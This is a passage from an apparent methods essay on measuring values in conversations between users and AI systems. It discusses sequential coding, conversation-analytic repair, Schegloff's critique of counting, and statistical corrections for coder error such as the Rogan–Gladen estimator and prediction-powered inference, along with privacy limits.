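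The method assumes that the coder detects the second speaker's code equally well whatever the first speaker has just said. The motivational interviewing manual has a rule that violates this assumption. If a counsellor observes that the client managed to stay away from cigarettes and the client says "uh huh", the coder records a step towards change. If the counsellor says the client has had a rough week and the client says "yeah", the coder records something neutral. Both readings are sensible, because the meaning of a "yes" depends on what it responds to. But some of the association between the speakers then comes from the rule. A client who said "yeah" to everything out of politeness could seem to produce change talk whenever the counsellor asked for it. The manual tells coders to exclude purely polite answers, but they may not always recognise them.

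Errors in the first speaker's codes matter too. Cases the coder misses end up in the comparison group and tend to weaken the contrast, just as users' unrecorded values do. In the Verona system, a sequence begins only when the coder notices a cue, so a doctor who overlooks the same faint hints as the coder will look more attentive than they are.

Results can also depend on how researchers group the codes. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, change talk followed statements classed as consistent with motivational interviewing 44 times, when chance alone would give 43. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes 97 emergency-department sessions in which consistent statements were the only kind that made change talk more likely. The clients were very different, which could explain the difference in results.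 But the study of people with intellectual disability also put questions and reflections about change into separate categories, and those led to change talk. The manual counts reflections and open questions as consistent, so if the emergency-department researchers followed it, the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) applies the idea to people working with an AI. A language model labelled every turn on both sides as carrying out the task, building a shared understanding, or both. The researchers then measured how likely each kind of turn was to come next. The same approach would work with value labels recorded for each turn.

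### What the next turn reveals

In all of these systems, a coder decides what a turn means. Conversation analysts instead look for evidence of how the speakers themselves understood it. According to Goodwin and Heritage's *Conversation Analysis* (1990), Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed this approach within sociology in the 1960s. Its next-turn proof procedure takes the meaning of a turn from how the other speaker treats it in the next turn.

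Suppose someone asks a friend "Are you busy on Saturday?" and the friend answers "Why, what needs moving?" The friend has evidently taken the question as the start of a request for help. If the first speaker replies "No, I've got a spare ticket", the friend guessed wrong. If the first speaker starts describing a sofa, the friend was probably right. Either way, the analyst can use the replies to work out what the first speaker meant, rather than relying on the question alone.

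Conversation analysts call such corrections repair, a term that covers all the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes that repair is observable evidence of a problem. The absence of repair is weaker evidence that there was no problem, since people sometimes leave a misunderstanding uncorrected out of tact or because it doesn't matter.

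### Whether to count at all

If the meaning of a turn depends so much on its place in a conversation, adding up thousands of turns may lose that meaning. Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, raised doubts about the denominator, the numerator and the domain of the data in any such count.

Researchers who count how often something happens in conversation should divide by the number of occasions on which it could relevantly have happened. Laughs per minute, for example, is a poor way to compare the friendliness of two conversations if one is about a holiday and the other about a funeral. The count of users' values in "Values in the Wild" has the same problem, because its filter selected conversations by what the AI had to do, not by whether the user had occasion to state a value.

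The numerator depends on what counts as an instance. Patients laugh more than doctors do, and usually they laugh alone. But a patient may laugh while admitting something embarrassing, and a considerate doctor may choose not to join in. Coders need to interpret both the patient's laugh and the doctor's silence before counting them, because a simple count would make patients look more cheerful than doctors.

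The domain matters because people talk differently in different settings. How patients talk in a consultation may be a poor guide to how they talk at dinner, and users may tell an AI different things than they would tell a friend.

Schegloff wasn't against numbers as such. In the interview *On conversation analysis*, he points out that his first published study in the field dealt with about 500 instances.

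Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, argued for formal coding, but acknowledged in the subtitle that some colleagues might think it heretical. In this approach, researchers first study individual cases closely to find which distinctions matter to the speakers, then turn those distinctions into codes. Some critics thought coding was more useful for raising new questions for close study than as the final step. Stivers and Rossi (2025), in *Finding codability*, explain that coding can show that a finding is robust and lets researchers test how conduct in a conversation relates to things outside it. They still consider coding worthwhile for conversation analysts only if the codes reflect what the participants themselves treat as important.

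This seems the better position for studying AI values, because a few close readings can't show whether Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. But Schegloff's objections apply to each count in such a comparison, and collecting a larger sample doesn't resolve them.

### An unstated value and four replies

The next-turn procedure can help with values that users don't state. Suppose a user is planning their father's 80th birthday and asks an AI which of two restaurants is closer to the motorway. The AI says the second is, and adds that it has step-free access, while the first is up a flight of stairs. The AI seems to have guessed that the user cares about accessibility.

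Under mixed rules, the coder records "accessibility" for the AI and nothing yet for the user. The user's next message could show whether the guess was right.

| User's next message | What it suggests about the guess | Likely result under mixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| "He's on a walking frame now, so the second one." | Right, and the user probably had it in mind already | AI-introduced |
| "I hadn't thought of that. Access is important." | Welcome, but new to the user | Mirrored |
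| "Stairs are fine. I just want a short drive for everyone." | Wrong | AI-introduced |
| "Thanks. Do they do cakes?" | Unclear | AI-introduced |

The first two results are reversed. In the first row, the user mentions a fact about their father but states no value, so a strict coder attributes a shared concern to the AI alone. In the second, the user states the value only because the AI raised it, but the coder records mirroring. The third result is correct, and the user's correction also shows what they actually wanted. In the fourth row, the user may have been relieved to hear about the stairs or may have skipped that sentence.

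Even the first reply isn't proof, because the user, who already knew about the walking frame, may not have connected it with the choice of restaurant until the AI mentioned stairs.

### What carries over to chat with an AI

Chat logs suit sequential methods because they record the order of messages and exactly where each turn begins and ends. Separate codes for the two speakers make sense because the assistant has a job to do, much as a counsellor does. The smoking study shows that researchers can learn something useful about an AI by comparing it with people in the same role.

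A typed chat has no tone of voice for coders to hear, though. Miller and colleagues tell coders never to work from a transcript alone, because they can't code reliably without tone and pace. A sarcastic "Sure you did" and a sincere one look the same in print. Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, found that combining what clients say with how they say it can make automated coding more reliable. But the AI has no more of the user's tone to go on than the coder does.

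Many chats with an AI also have no next turn. In a consultation, silence is itself a response, and the Verona system has a code for it. But a user who doesn't reply to an AI may be satisfied, annoyed, or busy with something else. Chats that continue are probably not typical, since people have more reason to write back when something was missing or wrong.

Even when users reply, they often respond to only part of a long answer. A counsellor's client can say "uh huh" or object after each point, but an AI may make ten points before the user can respond to any. If the user then asks about the fourth, the coder learns little about the user's reaction to the other nine.

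An AI's next turn may also be weaker evidence of what it understood than a person's next turn would be. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026) tested five language models in four-turn conversations, challenging their first answers in three ways. The models responded differently enough that users can't expect every AI to behave the same way. If an AI apologises and changes course after a challenge, this may show how that model reacts to pressure more than what it understood the user to want.

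Finally, repair depends on noticing the problem. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* cites Lucy Suchman's 1987 work on how unequal access to information can obstruct repair. The restaurant user could correct the AI because it mentioned the stairs. If it had silently dropped a third restaurant for having no lift, the user wouldn't have known there was anything to correct, and a coder looking only at the next turn would find no sign of a misunderstanding.

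## Ways to make the two sides comparable

Huang and colleagues coded Claude under both a broad rule and an explicit-only rule, but coded users only under an explicit-only rule. The easiest remedy is to add one prompt that codes users under the broad rule too. They could then report each result under all four combinations of rules.

### Coding both speakers under both rules

The table shows how this might look for the share of conversations with at least one value. Nobody has coded the users under the broad rule, so the table uses 64%, the share of conversations in which the response-type prompt found user values. The figure under the broad rule is probably higher.

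| | Users, explicit only (45%) | Users, explicit and implicit (64% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, explicit only (52%) | Claude ahead by 6.5 points | Users ahead by 13 points or more |
| Claude, explicit and implicit (99%) | Claude ahead by 53.5 points | Claude ahead by 34 points or less |

The published comparison is at the bottom left. The top right cell swaps the rules between the two speakers, and users come out ahead. That comparison is no fairer than the published one, but it shows that the choice of rules can determine which speaker seems to express values more often. The other two cells use matched or nearly matched rules. Claude probably expresses values more often in both, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

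The prompts would need some rewriting first. The broad prompt directs the coder to places where the AI endorses the user's values or redirects a request, and users have few chances to do either. A neutral version could ask for values that a speaker states, or shows by what they request, choose, accept or reject. Routine politeness should count for both speakers or for neither. The coder also needs the option to report no values, since many users write too little to reveal any. Anthropic recommends an explicit "nothing notable" option for any question that Claude must answer about every conversation.

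Recoding removes the difference in instructions. It doesn't remove differences in how much each speaker writes or in what their role lets them show.

### Hiding the other speaker

Each value prompt gives the coder the whole transcript, so what one speaker writes can affect the other's labels. Researchers could instead show the coder one speaker's turns at a time and replace "Human" and "Assistant" with neutral names. The coder's mistakes about the two speakers would then share fewer causes.

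Coding each side alone loses context. Suppose an AI offers a two-hour flight or a seven-hour train journey that causes less pollution, and the user replies "The second one, please." A coder who sees the offer might infer concern for the environment (or a fear of flying), but one who sees only the reply can't infer anything. The user's side probably loses more labels, because users' messages are shorter and depend more on what the AI has just written. If mirroring falls when the coder reads each side alone, part of the fall comes from removing contamination and part from losing context, and the totals don't separate the two. A neutral summary of the hidden turns would restore some context but could bring back some contamination.

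Neutral names may also do little to hide which speaker is the AI, because many assistants have a recognisable style. Researchers can check by asking the coder to guess. If the coder is nearly always right, the masking has failed.

The user's first message needs no masking because the AI hasn't written anything yet. If coders read only this message, the AI can't have influenced them or the user, and any value in the message came from the user first. But this method misses whatever the user reveals later, such as the father's walking frame in the restaurant example.

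### Swapping the role labels

A coder may judge the same words differently depending on who it is told wrote them, as Haverals and Martin found for literary style. Researchers can measure this effect for values by having the coder apply the same rule to the same passages twice, labelled once as the user's and once as the AI's. Suppose it records "professionalism" in 20% of the passages when they are labelled as the AI's and in 12% when they are labelled as the user's, so that the label accounts for 8 points. If the AI led by 15 points in the original comparison, the label could account for about half of that lead.

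Researchers can also average the two results for each passage. The averages don't depend on the label, even if the label's effect varies from text to text, as it did in Popov's experiment with filenames.

Swapping labels works best on passages that either speaker could have written, such as an opinion about a film. A whole transcript with the labels reversed would read strangely, with a "human" offering to assist and an "assistant" asking for help. Some of the label's effect may also be legitimate. A person who writes "take all the time you need" is probably being patient, while an assistant may write it to everyone, and averaging across the two labels discards that information.

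### Correcting the rates with human labels

Researchers can also leave the coder as it is and estimate how often it is wrong. People carefully label a sample of conversations, and comparing their labels with the coder's gives its sensitivity and specificity for each speaker. In the formula for the observed rate, collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

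Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false positives that the coder would produce if nobody held the value. The denominator then rescales what is left.

In one of the earlier examples, thrift guided the AI in 40% of conversations and users in 70%, but the coder recorded it in 44% and 35.6%. Sensitivity and specificity were 0.95 and 0.90 for the AI and 0.50 and 0.98 for users. Correcting each side with its own error rates restores the right order:

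AI: (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 40%

Users: (0.356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.336 / 0.48 = 70%

Using the AI's error rates for both sides would give users 30%, which slightly widens the AI's false lead. Fiedler found a larger error in real data. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. With separate error rates, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Separate rates avoided a confident but wrong result, but the grader judged Gemma's answers too poorly for the correction to show which model was more accurate.

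The interval is so wide because the estimator divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies every error in its inputs when that number is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n conversations, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The human-labelled sample has m₁ conversations with the value and m₀ without it. When n is 300,000, the first term is close to zero, so the precision depends almost entirely on the labelled sample.

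If people label a random 200 conversations in the thrift example, the 95% margin is about ±4 points for the AI and ±12 for users. The users' margin would be ±26 if sensitivity for them were 0.2 instead of 0.5. Ignoring the coder and counting only the 200 human labels would work better for users, giving ±6. According to the same paper's analysis, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 before the correction can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven language models tested in the paper met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

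For rare values, the corrected rate depends heavily on the coder's specificity. The coder recorded authenticity for 3.8% of users. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the corrected rate is 1.7% at a specificity of 97% and 5.7% at 99%. A sample of 200 conversations is too small to tell those specificities apart reliably.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the error rates at all. It takes the coder's rate for all conversations and adjusts it by the coder's average error in the labelled sample:

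estimate = coder's rate overall − (coder's rate in the sample − human labels' rate in the sample)

If the coder finds thrift in 35.6% of all conversations, but its rate in the sample is 34.4 points below the rate in the human labels, the estimate is 35.6 + 34.4 = 70%. A tuned version called PPI++ weights the coder by how informative it is, so if the coder is useless, the estimate relies only on the human labels.

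*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Applying its formulas to the thrift example, with the same 200 labelled conversations, gives these 95% margins:

| Method | AI | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.4 points | ±12.3 points |
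| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 points | ±5.6 points |

The coder adds little to the human labels when it codes users, even in the best case, but it nearly halves the margin when it codes the AI.

Prediction-powered inference can also correct estimates of mirroring when the coder makes the same mistake about both speakers. For each conversation in the labelled sample, people answer a single yes-or-no question about whether both speakers show the value. In the earlier example with paired errors, the coder recorded transparency for both speakers in 16% of conversations when the true figure was 4%. Answers to this question from a large enough random sample would reveal the 12-point excess however the errors arose, whereas correcting each speaker's rate separately would not.

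However, the labelled sample must resemble the full set. Suppose people label conversations from another source, where only 40% of users value thrift, and the coder has the same error rates there. The coder would record thrift for 21.2% of those users, 18.8 points too few. Adding 18.8 to the original 35.6 gives 54%, short of the true 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 70%, because it takes only the error rates from the labelled sample. It is the better choice when privacy rules force researchers to label conversations from elsewhere, provided that the error rates are the same in both sources.

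Both methods assume the human labels are correct. Annotators can judge what a user stated, or what a careful reader would infer, but they can't identify a value that doesn't show in the transcript. If the annotators and the coder both miss such a value, the coder looks more sensitive than it is and the correction is too small.

### Bounds when there are no labels

Researchers without labels can still calculate how inaccurate the coder would have to be for a conclusion to fail. If the coder never records a value that isn't there and detects a fraction s of the users who hold one, the true user rate is the recorded rate divided by s. This exceeds Claude's recorded rate once s falls below the users' recorded rate divided by Claude's, which is 2.2 / 16.6, or 13%.

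| Value | Claude, broad rule | Users, explicit only | Users lead if s is below | Claude's stated rate ÷ broad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% | 7% | 4% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% | 10% | 28% |
| clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% | 13% | 19% |
| accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% | 26% | 34% |
| efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% | 39% | 15% |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% | 63% | 40% |

If s could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 70%, Claude's lead on professionalism, thoroughness and clarity holds across the whole range, but its lead on the other three does not.

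The last column gives a rough idea of what s might be, because it shows how much an explicit-only rule finds on Claude's side. At the same rates, users would lead on professionalism, efficiency and authenticity, as they did when the coder counted only statements for both speakers. But the 4% for professionalism is probably too low, because Claude's stated rate leaves out routine professionalism.

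One can also bound the mirroring rate without assuming that the coder misses users' values at random. The coder recorded authenticity for users in 3.8% of conversations and for both speakers in 1.65%. If the coder catches only half of the users who value authenticity (s = 0.5), it misses them in another 3.8% of conversations. Claude may have shown authenticity in none of those conversations or in all of them, so the true mirroring rate is between 22% and 72%.

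Even 22% is more than three times Claude's base rate of 6.0%. The lowest possible lift is s times the recorded lift, so the finding that Claude shows authenticity more often when users value it holds if the coder catches more than 14% of those users. The threshold for professionalism is about a third. But when s is 0.5, the AI-introduced share for authenticity could be anywhere from 9% to 73%, so the data give very little information about how often Claude brought it up unprompted. All these bounds assume that the coder makes no false positives on either side. Paired errors could still produce a lift where there is no real association.

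### Asking users what they value

The surest way to find out about unstated values is to ask. Yun and colleagues asked the 20 people who texted their chatbot. The participants had six to ten sessions each and sent 159 messages on average. They filled in the values questionnaire themselves and judged the model's predictions in a long interview.

On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the model's prediction matched the person's own answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random answers would match 17% of the time and come within a point 44% of the time. The model's predictions came within a point 79% of the time for achievement but only 49% for wealth. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

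A broad coding rule would make some of the model's mistakes more likely. The model concluded that one participant cared little about national security because the subject had never come up, though he had rated it 5 out of 6. In another case, it treated a remark about a cheap but good kebab as evidence of the participant's attitude to wealth.

Models can partly recover unstated values from a month of chat, but a single conversation with Claude usually contains far less evidence. The questionnaire also measures what people value in general, which may not be what guided a particular request. For example, someone who values adventure may still want the safest way to clean a gutter.

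To check value coding, a study could ask consenting users right after a conversation what had mattered to them in it. Their answers would help estimate how many unstated values the coder misses, which annotators can't do. Users should answer before they see the coder's list. The man who cared about national security began to doubt his own answer when he read the model's explanation. Volunteers may differ from other users. Yun and colleagues recruited theirs through personal and professional networks, and all were in their twenties.

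### Fixing both speakers' values in advance

With simulated users, researchers can choose the users' values instead of having to discover them. *Model vs. User* (Liscio and colleagues, October 2026) did this for two conflicts, self-direction against security and concern for others against power. The conversations had four setups: neither speaker had a target value to promote, only the simulated user had one, both had the same one, or the two had opposite ones. The researchers tracked the assistant's values with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates value scores from a model's internal activity.

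When the two speakers pushed in opposite directions, the assistant's default preference affected the outcome more than which speaker pushed which way. Without steering, the assistants favoured self-direction and concern for others. Those values prevailed in 39 of the 48 combinations of conflict, model, steering method and direction.

The scores also changed quickly. In one condition, the assistant was instructed to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. With Qwen as the assistant, the score began at 2.10 in favour of self-direction but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. A single label for the whole conversation would not show this change.

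This design fixes both speakers' targets but measures only the assistant. The researchers didn't check how clearly the user model expressed its value, and they didn't validate the probe against human judgments. The probe also reads the assistant's state after it has processed the whole conversation, so the user's words might affect the score.

The same setup could test a value coder, though. Researchers could instruct a simulated user to value thrift but never mention it, then count how often the coder detects it. That would estimate the coder's sensitivity to unstated thrift, and testing it on simulated users without the instruction would estimate its specificity. No real person's privacy would be at stake. The main risk is that the simulated user may hint at thrift more obviously than people do, which would make the coder look more accurate than it is.

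### Privacy and access

Most of these remedies need more information about users, and collecting it raises privacy concerns. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values, even though most were not uneasy about seeing their own chats analysed. Chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a participant's mother or roommate.

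Anthropic's usage tool protects people by releasing only group totals. It suppresses any group, or overlap between groups, with too few users. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results, and they identified none.

The protection limits what researchers can compare. If 1% of users in a language express a certain value, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain 50 of them, and splitting those by Claude's response and task type could leave only a handful in each group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which would rule out more of these comparisons. Researchers can sometimes get around the limit by filtering conversations on one feature and then cross-tabulating two others, as Huang and colleagues did for mirroring, but each filtered group must still be large enough.

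A bigger limitation is that nobody can check the labels against the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. Its own teams revise their questions over several weeks, but outside researchers couldn't do the same, because each revision would have needed another privacy review.

Coding under both rules fits within these limits fairly well. The tool could code users under the broad rule and release only the total number of conversations with an implied value, without naming the values. Labelling a subsample doesn't fit, because someone has to read the conversations. It requires consenting users or public data.

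Anyone can read WildChat's conversations and check the labels. But these conversations lean towards casual and creative use, unlike Claude's, so WildChat is better suited to measuring the coder's errors than to estimating how often Claude's users hold a value. Even the error rates may not apply to Claude's conversations, because a request for a poem and a request for a business plan reveal different amounts about the person asking. Researchers could estimate the rates separately for each kind of task in WildChat. If the rates differ widely, a single correction for all of Claude's conversations would be unreliable.
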